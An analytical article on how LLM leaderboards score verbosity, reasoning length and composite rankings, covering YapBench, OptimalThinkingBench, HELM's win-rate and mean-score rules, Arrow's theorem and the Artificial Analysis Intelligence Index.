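*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* introduced YapBench in January 2026. The benchmark needs no judge because it uses only prompts whose ideal answer is very short. Of its 304 prompts, 60 are unclear inputs, such as "help" or a row of dots, for which a brief request for clarification is enough. Another 126 are simple factual questions, and 118 ask for one line of code.

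The makers wrote a minimal sufficient answer to each prompt, cutting it until any further cut would make it wrong or unclear. They rewrote or dropped prompts on which they kept disagreeing about the minimum. For "Who wrote 1984?", the baseline is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. If L is the length of a model's reply and B the length of the baseline,

YapScore = max(0, L − B)

The reply "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25 characters, so its YapScore is 12. Replies shorter than the baseline get no bonus. Subtracting works better than dividing because the baselines are short. For example, the baseline for the freezing point of water is "0", so dividing would make "0°C" count as three times as long as it should be.

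The overall score is the average of three medians:

YapIndex = (median for unclear inputs + median for facts + median for code) / 3

The median keeps a rare, very long reply from dominating a model's score. If five replies are 0, 5, 10, 20 and 3,000 characters too long, the median excess is 10 and the mean is 607. But the median ignores the very long reply completely, so a model could write an essay in reply to 40% of simple questions and still have the same YapIndex as one that never did. The paper therefore recommends looking at the worst cases separately.

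Its results cover 76 models and settings. Lower scores are better, and all figures are in characters.

| Model | Unclear inputs | Facts | One-line code | YapIndex | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 | 1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66.3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98.0 | 12 |
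| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 | 68 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427.0 | 76 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is clearly first, since its score is accurate to within about 5 characters and the runner-up, Kimi K2, scores 44.7. Many of the lower places are uncertain. For example, the models from 9th to 14th are within 14 characters of one another, and most of their margins of error are larger than that.

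Newer models were slightly wordier on average, but release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation. GLM-4.7 and GLM-4.5, from the same company, rank fourth and last, so a developer can evidently change how wordy its models are from one version to the next.

Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 have almost the same YapIndex, but they add unneeded text to different kinds of answers. Grok adds 263 characters to a typical factual answer and almost nothing to a line of code, while GPT-5 adds 8.5 to the factual answer and writes too much when the input is unclear. If factual questions had half the weight instead of a third, GPT-5 would score 78 and Grok 139. Equal weights also don't give the three categories equal influence, because the excess is often largest for code. Gemini 2.0 Flash has one of the best results on factual questions, with an excess of 40 characters, but ranks 50th because its median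 excess on code is 666.5 characters.

### What YapBench loses by ignoring quality

YapBench does not check whether replies are correct. Its paper argues that a check would add little because nearly any chatbot can answer these prompts, and it aims to measure verbosity separately from other qualities. Leaving out correctness is sensible for one component of a composite ranking, but it makes the YapIndex unsuitable as a ranking on its own. The wrong answer "Sydney" gets a perfect YapScore on the question about Australia's capital because it is shorter than "Canberra". A model that returned nothing would have a YapIndex of zero and replace GPT-3.5 Turbo in first place.

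The extra text also varies in value. When asked for the largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that a desert is defined by low precipitation rather than heat. Many readers would otherwise think the answer was a mistake. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet, then added that Pluto has a larger diameter, even though the same reply gave Mercury's diameter as 4,879 km and Pluto's as 2,377 km. The YapScore penalises a helpful explanation as much as a false statement of the same length.

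A benchmark builder could partly fix this by crediting brevity only when the answer is correct. That would remove the reward for "Sydney" and for silence, but it still wouldn't distinguish the note about deserts from the error about Pluto.

The YapScore also leaves out hidden reasoning, the text that many models generate before their visible reply. For example, when Olmo 3.1 32B Think received the prompt "1", it reasoned for several hundred words about what the user might want, but the YapScore counted only the eight words of its reply, "How can I help you? Ask me anything!"

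Turning on reasoning can make a model's visible answers longer or shorter. DeepSeek V3.2's YapIndex fell from 426 to 215, Qwen Plus's rose from 267 to 800, and Claude Opus 4.5's barely changed. So a short visible answer is not evidence that the model produced little text in total.

### OptimalThinkingBench: hidden reasoning on easy questions

Hidden reasoning differs from a long reply in that users wait and pay for it but don't have to read it. It can also make the answer much better, so a flat penalty on all reasoning would favour models that fail at hard problems. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim et al., 2025) therefore counts reasoning tokens only on easy questions and combines the result with accuracy on hard ones.

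The easy set has 1,327 general questions from 72 fields and 133 simple maths problems. One question is how long a 1-metre steel rod is in centimetres. For each limit t, the researchers calculate the share of questions that a model answers correctly with fewer than t reasoning tokens. They then average this share over all limits from 0 to 1,000.

The average sounds complicated, but it comes down to a proportional penalty on each answer. A correct answer that took 300 tokens fails every limit up to 300 and passes the remaining 700, so it earns 0.7. In general, with T reasoning tokens,

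credit for a correct answer = max(0, 1 − T / 1,000)

Each 100 tokens take off 10%, until nothing is left at 1,000. Wrong answers earn nothing, however brief.

The hard set has 550 puzzles of 11 types, such as mazes and logic problems, and 60 problems from mathematics competitions. The benchmark does not penalise reasoning on this set. The final score is the harmonic mean of the average credit on the easy questions and accuracy on the hard ones, both out of 100. Aggarwal and colleagues tested 33 models, some with reasoning both on and off.

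| Model | Easy: accuracy | Easy: reasoning tokens | Easy: credit | Hard: accuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.5 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1 | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning on | 99.3 | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning off | 97.4 | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off | 96.9 | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |
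| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 98.3 | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |
| Magistral Small | 95.7 | 3,303 | 6.4 | 42.9 | 11.2 |

No model did well on both parts. Most reasoning models used more than 1,000 tokens on an easy question for little gain in accuracy, while models without reasoning failed most of the hard problems. The amount of reasoning also depended on superficial features. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question led the Qwen3 models to use about 42 more tokens.

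The harmonic mean has a large effect on the scores. Under an arithmetic mean, Claude Sonnet 4 would score 64.8 with reasoning on or off. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 3.5% of the hard problems, would score 44.3 and beat Qwen3-235B with reasoning on. The harmonic mean gives Llama 6.6, a much more sensible score.

The limit of 1,000 tokens is just as important. Qwen3-235B scored lower with reasoning on than off, even though reasoning nearly tripled its accuracy on hard problems. For the two modes to tie, the reasoning mode's credit on easy problems would have to rise from 14.6 to 22.2, and the published averages imply that a limit of about 2,200 tokens would achieve this. The paper explains that a limit can be too low or too high to be useful, but doesn't justify choosing 1,000. A user who can wait a few extra seconds might well prefer the reasoning mode despite its lower score.

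A short instruction can also reverse the order of two models. With the standard prompt, Qwen3-14B scored 30.3 and Qwen3-8B scored 24.3. With a prompt labelled "Only Answer", Qwen3-8B's score rose to 36.8, mainly because it reasoned less about easy questions.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried a router, a separate model that turned reasoning on only for questions it classified as complex. It raised the Qwen3 models' average from 24.3 to 46.9. A perfect router would have reached 61.2, so the models already had most of the ability they needed in one mode or the other.

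### How the easy and hard questions were chosen

The benchmark's quality depends on how well it separates easy questions from hard ones. Llama 4 Maverick wrote the general questions and their answers, then answered each question eight times and judged whether the answers matched. A question stayed in the set only if all eight did. This removes many ambiguous questions, but a mistake that Maverick makes every time would pass the filter and become the official answer.

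The grading can also be doubtful. One question asks which layer of the atmosphere protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation, and the expected answer is the ozone layer. A model replied that it was the stratosphere, "as it contains the ozone layer". The researchers present this as an error caused by overthinking, although the reply names the ozone layer and correctly places it in the stratosphere.

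Questions that are easy for Maverick may also be harder for a small model. Reasoning raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on the general questions by 3.7 points, while the larger Qwen3 models gained less than one point. Some of the small model's reasoning was therefore useful, but the formula still penalises it.

The easy maths problems seem to count for far more than their share of the questions. Qwen3-8B's easy credit is 16.3 overall and 30.5 without the maths. Its published averages make sense only if the 133 maths problems together count as much as the 1,327 general questions. Models reason much more about maths, so this weighting considerably lowers the scores of reasoning models.

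For the hard set, the researchers started with 100 types of puzzle and kept those on which a small reasoning model clearly beat a much larger model without reasoning. The paper gives the required margin as 10 points in one place and 30 in another. Models without reasoning therefore do poorly on this set partly because of how the puzzles were chosen. The puzzles can fairly test whether a model reasons when it needs to, but they can't show how often real users' questions require reasoning.

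The benchmark's 72 fields include physics and clinical medicine, but it contains no difficult questions about them. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) overlooks this when it cites the benchmark as evidence about which tasks benefit from reasoning and describes the 72 fields as ones where reasoning brings little or no benefit.

### Later evidence on overthinking

The 33 models are from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026. Research from 2026 supports the broader claim that extra reasoning often adds nothing. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2026) found that GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models gained no accuracy on basic maths when their reasoning effort went from low to medium to high. But the same paper reports that accuracy dropped by up to 36% when a token limit cut reasoning short.

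*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured how accuracy changed as six open models reasoned. Depending on the model, 41–74% of the reasoning came after accuracy peaked, and accuracy ended 6–13 points below that peak. Some of this drop would appear even if the underlying accuracy were flat, because the highest point of a noisy curve is usually above its end.

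*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) similarly found that models often reached the correct answer and then abandoned it as they kept reasoning. It compared their results with those of an ideal strategy that stops as soon as the answer is correct. No model can follow that strategy without already knowing the answer, so the gap between the two is an upper limit on how much better stopping could improve results.

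The paper also found that the amount of reasoning a problem required was largely the same across models, even when the models used different amounts. This suggests that the required amount depends on the problem and not just on the model. A benchmark that penalises excess reasoning could then set a separate allowance for each question, as TREC did with facts, instead of dividing questions into easy and hard.

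### What each design needs, and how it can fail

| | Engineering benchmark | YapBench | OptimalThinkingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the makers need | A judge that recognises padding | A minimal answer to every prompt | Questions that need no reasoning |
| Text that costs points | Padding anywhere in the solution | Visible text beyond the minimum | Hidden reasoning on easy questions |
| Text that costs nothing | Padding the judge misses | Hidden reasoning | The visible answer |
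| Score for an empty answer | 0, the worst possible | 0, the best possible | 0, the worst possible |

The judge is the only one of the three that could assess a long answer to a complicated question. Nobody can write a single minimal version of a 1,200-word essay or a comparison of two cancer treatments, and such tasks may need plenty of reasoning. But the judge is also the most expensive of the three and the hardest to check. Each engineering solution took 11 calls to the judge and about 55,000 input tokens, and the result still changed drastically with a different judge. Recent judges may also have already penalised padding when scoring the individual stages.

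Written baselines are easy to use, because a program only has to count characters, and anyone can dispute them in public. Small mistakes in them hardly matter when models write hundreds of characters too many. The YapBench paper gives the freezing point of water as "0" in one example and "0°C" in another, a difference of two characters. That would be noticeable for GPT-5's factual answers, which have a median excess of 8.5 characters. The prompts are also public, so a developer could train a model to be terse on similar questions and leave its other answers as wordy as before.

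New easy questions are simple to generate, which makes OptimalThinkingBench harder to memorise. Its main loophole is that it counts only tokens that the model marks as reasoning. A model that worked through an easy question in 900 tokens of visible text would receive full credit, while one that did the same work in hidden text would lose 90% of it. YapBench has the opposite loophole, because it counts only visible text. A developer could improve a model's score on either benchmark by moving text between the reasoning and the visible answer, without reducing the total. A composite that included both benchmarks would catch this, provided that the builder measured them on the same questions.

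## HELM: how the combining rule alone changes the order

The combining rule can change the order of models even when length isn't part of the ranking. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a useful example because its makers changed their rule and explained why. HELM is a family of leaderboards that Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched in November 2022. The leaderboards are still online, but the maintainers stopped adding new evaluations on June 1, 2026, according to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

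### From win rates to mean scores

Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, compared about 30 models on tests that ranged from school maths to legal reasoning and translation. The tests used different measures. An average would have been easy to understand, but the team doubted that it made sense to average different kinds of measure. They ranked the models by mean win rate instead:

mean win rate = average over tests of (other models beaten / number of other models)

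A model that beats 24 of 30 rivals on one test and 18 on another has win rates of 0.8 and 0.6, so its mean win rate is 0.7. The calculation uses only the order of the models on each test, so the units of the scores don't matter. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that a mean win rate depends on the full set of models being compared and has no meaning by itself.

HELM Lite had no length penalty, but its automatic grading was strict about format, so a wordy model sometimes got no credit for a correct answer. GPT-4 came first, and the newer GPT-4 Turbo did worse because it followed the instructions less well.

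HELM Capabilities, which followed in March 2025, ranked 22 models by their mean score on five tests. Stanford CRFM said it dropped the mean win rate because that measure depends on which models are compared, and because tiny differences in score can reverse ranks.

Four of the tests already produced scores from 0 to 1. The fifth was WildBench, on which three judge models graded each answer from 1 to 10. HELM averaged their grades and rescaled the result:

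rescaled grade = (grade − 1) / 9

HELM's formula converts a WildBench grade of 8 to 0.78, and each extra grade point adds 0.11. On WildBench's own scale, each point would have added 0.20, giving WildBench almost twice as much influence on the composite. HELM also used the WildBench score that has no length rule.

Such details matter when the leaders are close. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet second with 0.674. With five tests, about 0.025 more on one of them would have tied Claude with Gemini. On WildBench, that is less than a quarter of a grade point.

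### Why the other entrants matter

Suppose model P scores 90 and 60 on two tests, and model Q scores 80 and 70. Each wins one test, so they tie on mean win rate, and both have a mean score of 75. Now suppose we add one or both of two weaker models, R with scores of 85 and 50 and S with scores of 70 and 65.

| Models in the ranking | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | – |
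| P, Q and R | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | – |
| P, Q and S | 0.50 | 0.75 | – | 0.25 |
| All four | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

R breaks the tie because its 85 on the first test falls between P's 90 and Q's 80. P beats R on that test and Q doesn't, while both beat R on the second test. S helps Q because its score on the second test falls between theirs. Adding a model that scores either above both P and Q or below both on each test doesn't change the gap in wins between them.

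This gives companies a way to manipulate the ranking. The developer of P could enter R, a worse version of P, and P would move ahead of Q without improving.

Under the mean score, P and Q stay tied at 75 whichever other models enter. The tie can break if the builder uses min–max normalisation, which rescales scores using the highest and lowest results in the current ranking. P then gets 0.75 and Q 0.50 when R enters, and the reverse when S does, exactly as under the mean win rate. HELM's formula avoids this because it uses the ends of the grading scale, 1 and 10, which don't change when new models enter.

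### Both rules on the same results

HELM Long Context, a leaderboard from September 2025, compares 11 models on very long inputs. Stanford CRFM ranked them by mean score but also published every test result, so anyone can calculate the mean win rates. The table shows the top eight models, with a tie on a test counting as half a win.

| Model | Mean score | Place | Mean win rate | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
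| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 2 | 0.65 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 5 | 0.72 | 2 |
| Nova Premier | 0.500 | 6 | 0.49 | 6 (tied) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.497 | 7 | 0.49 | 6 (tied) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.469 | 8 | 0.49 | 6 (tied) |

GPT-4.1 ranks first by both mean score and mean win rate, but GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick swap places. The mini model led Maverick by 0.04 and 0.09 on two question-answering tests. Maverick led by 0.07 on a quiz about novels, by 0.007 on finding a passage in a long conversation, and by 0.001 on summarising novels. The mini model has the higher mean score because its two leads add up to more than Maverick's three. Maverick has the higher mean win rate, which depends on how many rivals a model beats. Its 0.07 lead on the quiz gave it a large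 advantage because four other models scored between the two. Maverick beat eight rivals there, while the mini model beat two and tied with one.

Maverick's lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash depends on how each did against Google's smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Against each other, Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash have two wins each and a tie. Maverick beat Flash Lite on all five tests, but Gemini 2.0 Flash lost to it on summaries, by 0.151 to 0.155. Without Flash Lite in the ranking, Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash would tie for second place.

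The mean score gives more influence to tests with a wider spread of scores. Summary scores ran only from 0.110 to 0.176, while scores on one of the question-answering tests ran from 0.35 to 0.70. The summary test therefore had about a fifth as much influence, although both had the same official weight. Llama 4 Scout wrote the best summaries, but this barely raised its mean score. With min–max normalisation, the models in second to fifth place would all score between 0.689 and 0.699. Each test also had only 100 questions, so the order of those four is probably unreliable under any rule.

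### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every voting rule of a certain kind has a flaw. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to leaderboards by treating tests as voters and models as candidates. It covers rules that use only each model's rank on each test and return one overall ranking. In their version, with at least three tests and three models, no such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

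- Universality: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings on the tests.
- Pareto efficiency: a model that beats another on every test also ranks above it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two models depends only on which of them ranks higher on each test.
- Non-dictatorship: no single test settles the order of every pair of models regardless of the other tests.

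The mean win rate fails independence, as the example of P and Q showed, but meets the other three conditions. A builder could restore independence by using majority rule, which means comparing two models at a time and ranking the one that wins more tests higher. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* notes that Arrow also required the result to be an ordering, and majority rule can produce a cycle instead.

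An example from Zhang and Hardt illustrates both problems. Four tests rank three models in the order X, Y, Z, three tests rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y on six tests, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five, so majority rule goes round in a circle. The mean win rate does give an order, with X and Y tied on 10 wins out of 18. Then a fourth model arrives that loses to Y on all nine tests and to X on six. Y now has 19 wins out of 27 and X has 16, so Y leads, although X, Y and Z compare with one another exactly as before. (The paper prints 17 wins for X, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

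The theorem proves that a rank-based rule must fail for some possible set of results. It does not show that such failures are common or severe, and they may never occur if the tests mostly agree. It also does not imply that all rules are equally arbitrary.

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover the mean score, because the mean uses the size of each lead as well as the ranks. The mean also breaks Arrow's independence condition, if the condition is read literally, because two models can win the same tests as before and still change places when one of the leads grows. But new entrants can't change the order of existing models as long as the scales are fixed, and this is the property a leaderboard needs most. A model that beats another on every test also has the higher mean, and the mean works for every set of scores.

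The mean assumes that a point on one test is worth as much as a point on another. Zhang and Hardt object that a test with widely spread scores can determine the ranking almost by itself. Even when the scales match, one test may be easier to improve on, and the mean then favors progress on that test.

HELM Capabilities has this problem even though it puts all scores on a scale of 0 to 1. A model that guesses at random scores 0.25 on a test with four options per question and 0.10 on one with ten. On WildBench, a mediocre grade of 5 out of 10 becomes 0.44. For a leaderboard that keeps adding models, fixed scales with known faults still seem better than a ranking that depends on which models are being compared. Readers can at least recalculate a mean with their own weights.

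### Varied tests make the order less stable

Zhang and Hardt also measured how unstable existing rankings are. Their measure of diversity, W, describes how much the tests disagree about the order of the models. With n tests and m models, add up each model's ranks over all the tests and let Σ be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

W = 1 − 12Σ / [n²(m³ − m)]

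If two tests rank three models identically, the totals are 2, 4 and 6, Σ is 8, and W is 0. If the tests rank them in opposite orders, every total is 4, Σ is 0, and W is 1.

Sensitivity measures how far the overall order can move after changes that supposedly shouldn't matter. For rankings by win rate, Zhang and Hardt searched for the set of weaker models that would most reorder the top fifth of the models when added to the ranking. For rankings by mean score, they replaced some of the correct answers in each test with random ones, which brings the models' scores closer together but keeps their expected order on that test. They reported the share of model pairs that swapped places and the largest move by any model, as a fraction of the longest possible move.

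| Ranking by mean score | Diversity | Pairs swapped | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

GLUE and SuperGLUE consist of similar language tasks, while the Open LLM Leaderboard mixed maths, science and common sense. In the worst case, one of the leaderboard's top 100 models moved about 85 places. When benchmarks ranked models by mean score, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of swapped pairs and 0.77 with the largest move. When they ranked models by win rate, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50.

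The fitted trend lines include two artificial benchmarks, one made of identical tests and one of random scores. If the correlations include them too, part of the trade-off comes from the choice of data points. Some trade-off is unavoidable, though, because any reasonable rule gives the same order when all the tests agree, but once they disagree, the order depends on how much each one counts.

Whether the changes were irrelevant is also debatable. Random answers reduce the differences between models on a test, which affects a mean in the same way as giving the test less weight. The main experiment let one test count at least 100 times as much as another, which few builders would call trivial. A milder version, which left at least half of each test intact, is more convincing. Weights could differ by at most a factor of two, yet a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still move about 45 places.

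The win-rate results are less dramatic than they look. In more than half of the 11 rankings, some model in the top fifth could move at least half the length of that group. But seven of the 11 rank the same 26 image generators, whose top fifth is about five models, so half its length is only two places.

These are also worst cases, found by a computer search for the most damaging change. The papers that found steady rankings under several combining rules tried a few reasonable alternatives, so the two sets of results don't conflict. A composite score built from varied measures can give a fairly stable ranking in ordinary use, but someone with different priorities could still reasonably reject that ranking.

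### Leaving some models unranked

A builder can also leave some pairs of models unranked. Under a dominance rule, one model ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. If each model is better on some component, neither ranks above the other. This partial order avoids Arrow's problem because it doesn't have to rank every pair, and adding a model doesn't change the order of the existing ones.

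Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, tried this on 354 combinations of a language model and the settings with which it picks each next word. They measured the coherence, variety and predictability of the texts. On 1,314 prompts from Wikipedia articles, they compared three ways of summarising the results:

- A version of the Bradley–Terry model counted dominance as a win and everything else as a tie. It put a version of Mistral 7B first.
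- A single score that combined the three measures put a version of Falcon 2 first and a different version of Mistral last.
- A method that looks for the most typical partial order across prompts left the top five from the Bradley–Terry ranking unranked against one another.

Of the three, the partial order best reflects conflicts between the measures, but it often isn't much help. In the running example, model A is the most complete, C is the most accurate and clear, and B beats each of them on at least one measure, so dominance doesn't rank any of them above another. Garces Arias and colleagues consider a plain list of undominated methods too uninformative for large comparisons, so they looked for typical patterns instead.

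Dominance can also give tiny differences too much weight. On HELM Long Context, GPT-4.1 dominates six of its ten rivals. It falls short of dominating Llama 4 Maverick by 0.001 on one test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout by 0.002. If differences below 0.01 didn't count, only Palmyra X5 would remain unranked against it. A builder who uses dominance should therefore set a margin, ideally one based on the noise in each test.

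### Shortness as one more component

A builder could add shortness to the composite score as an ordinary component instead of applying a separate length penalty. The effect would depend heavily on the combining rule.

Under the mean win rate, models A, B and C score 0.50, 0.33 and 0.67 before length is counted. Their answers are 4,000, 2,000 and 1,500 characters long, so their win rates for shortness are 0, 0.5 and 1. With shortness as the fourth of four equal components, A and B tie at 0.375 and C leads with 0.75. The scores would be the same if the lengths were 2,001, 2,000 and 1,999 characters, because being shorter by one character counts as much as being shorter by thousands. In a large ranking with many models of similar length, a developer could pass a dozen rivals by trimming a few words. Once a model's answers were the shortest, though, trimming them further would not raise its score.

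The mean score does account for the size of the difference, but it requires converting characters into points. Suppose an empty answer gets 100 points for shortness, and the points fall linearly to 0 at some maximum length. The table shows the four-component means for three maximum lengths.

| Length that scores 0 for shortness | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 characters | 62.5 | 72.0 | 73.8 | C |
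| 20,000 characters | 77.5 | 79.5 | 79.4 | B |
| 200,000 characters | 82.0 | 81.8 | 81.1 | A |

Each model comes first under one of the three scales, although shortness has a weight of 25% in all of them. B overtakes C when the scale's maximum passes about 16,700 characters, and A overtakes B at 100,000. The shortness component is a straight-line penalty like HealthBench's, except that its rate is implicit in the choice of scale. HealthBench's published rate of points per 500 characters is much easier to check than a "shortness" component with a weight of 25%.

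A model that returned nothing would get full marks for shortness under either rule. Its composite would be 25 points by mean score and 0.25 by mean win rate, which is more than the weakest three models earned on HELM Long Context.

With dominance, adding shortness as a component almost always leaves more models unranked. A model that was better on every other component but wrote one character more would no longer rank above the other model. Shortness could create a new ranking only between two models that were equal on everything else. Since longer answers often score higher for completeness, such a leaderboard might rank very few models.

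## Artificial Analysis: nine tests, fixed weights and no length penalty

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted arithmetic mean of nine tests on fixed scales, and answer length plays no direct part in it. The company behind it, which tests AI models independently, reports token use, cost and speed beside the score instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5.0 on October 27, 2026. The current version, 5.0.1, has the same tests and weights:

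| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase | Produce reports and other files for 91 business tasks | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out 657 workflows across business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer 100 questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make 132 changes to open-source software | 15% |
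| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete 66 technical tasks by typing commands | 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete 70 research tasks by typing commands | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Answer 3,000 factual questions | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoid wrong guesses on the same questions | 5% |
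| | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who keeps a gallery of language models, lists the category scores of Mistral Large 4 as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Their mean is 26.05, and the model's published total is 26.0. (The company also runs HealthBench, but outside the index.)

### What the components reward

AA-Briefcase gives a model a folder of simulated business files and asks for finished documents. Judge models check each submission against a rubric. They also compare pairs of submissions on the depth of the analysis and on how professional the document looks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which documents the method, describes how the three results become one Elo rating and then a fraction:

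component = (Elo − 500) / 2,000, limited to the range 0 to 1

The Elo scale fixes GPT-5.5 at medium effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons, at 1,000 points, or 25%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the test in October with 1,812 points, or 65.6%. That 812-point gap means odds of about 107 to 1 in Claude Sonnet 5.5's favor and accounts for 6.1 points of the index.

The scale's 2,000-point range affects how much an Elo lead counts. A lead of 200 points adds 1.5 points to the index. If the scale ran from 500 to 2,000 instead, the same lead would add 2 points, although the official weight would still be 15%. Artificial Analysis says it may adjust the scale as models improve. It freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so new models can't change existing models' scores, whereas they could under HELM's win rates. The disadvantage, as Raschka notes, is that the rating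 on a model's page can later differ from the one used in its total.

Scoring presentation rewards models that lay out a document well. That is reasonable for a report that will go to a client, but Arena tries to remove the influence of headings and bold text from its ranking. Length may also affect the comparisons, even though the index has no length rule, because one of the judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, marked padded answers down in the experiment by Lukassen and colleagues.

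The index counts AA-Omniscience as two separate parts. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, so on its own it would reward guessing. The other part is 1 minus the hallucination rate. That rate measures how often the model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer.

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and declines the other 50. If it instead guesses on one of those 50, a correct guess raises accuracy by one percentage point, which adds 0.1 points to the index. A wrong guess raises the hallucination rate from 0 to 1 in 50, or 2%, which subtracts 0.1 points. Guessing therefore raises the expected index only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

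GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), so it earned about 2 of the 5 points available for this part of the score. If it had declined to answer each time it guessed wrongly, it would have gained almost 3 points, roughly its gap to the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. A model that declines every question would also get all 5 points under this rule.

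On five of the nine tests, which carry half the total weight, a single failure can reduce the score for a task to zero. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a workflow if the model breaks a guardrail, a condition that was true at the start and had to stay true. FrontierCode gives zero if a code change fails any check that a maintainer would require it to pass before accepting it. The two Terminal-Bench tests require every check on a task to pass, and GDP.pdf requires an answer to meet every criterion in its rubric.

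GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria per question. If a model met each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all of them in 26% of its attempts. At 95% it would do so in 52%, so halving the errors doubles the score. Requiring every criterion to be met suits users who need work they can rely on without checking it. But an answer that misses one minor criterion scores the same as one that misses them all, so Artificial Analysis publishes the average share of criteria met as a secondary figure.

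All-or-nothing grading also tends to favour longer answers, as HealthBench's raw scores do. For example, on the company's separate index of coding agents, GPT-6.2 Sol lost 14 points on a question-answering test because it left out key facts more often than its predecessor.

### Tokens, cost and time beside the score

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index with 65 points. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model cost $26.54 per task, more than any of the 72 others in its comparison group, and took 44.1 minutes per task, against a median of 12.9. It produced 275 million output tokens over the whole index, against a median of 72.8 million.

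The page calls the token count "Verbosity", but the count includes the model's reasoning and the commands it runs while working, most of which nobody reads. Two models with the same count could write a two-page memo and a twenty-page one, so the figure won't help a reader choose a model that writes shorter reports.

Ranking models by tokens used can also give a different order from ranking them by cost. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in September, and both scored 61. Astra used fewer tokens but cost more to run, because its price per token was two and a half times as high. It would therefore rank above Sol if the tie were broken by tokens, but below it if the tie were broken by cost.

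The next table shows how the results would change if a reader deducted points for cost. The scores are from November. The costs of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are from October, and the cost of GPT-6.2 Sol is calculated from Artificial Analysis' statement that it is about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's.

| Model | Index | Cost per task | Minus 0.25 points per dollar | Minus 0.5 points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
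| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 | 58.4 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | $10.04 | 56.5 | 54.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 | 55.4 | 53.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $0.94 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

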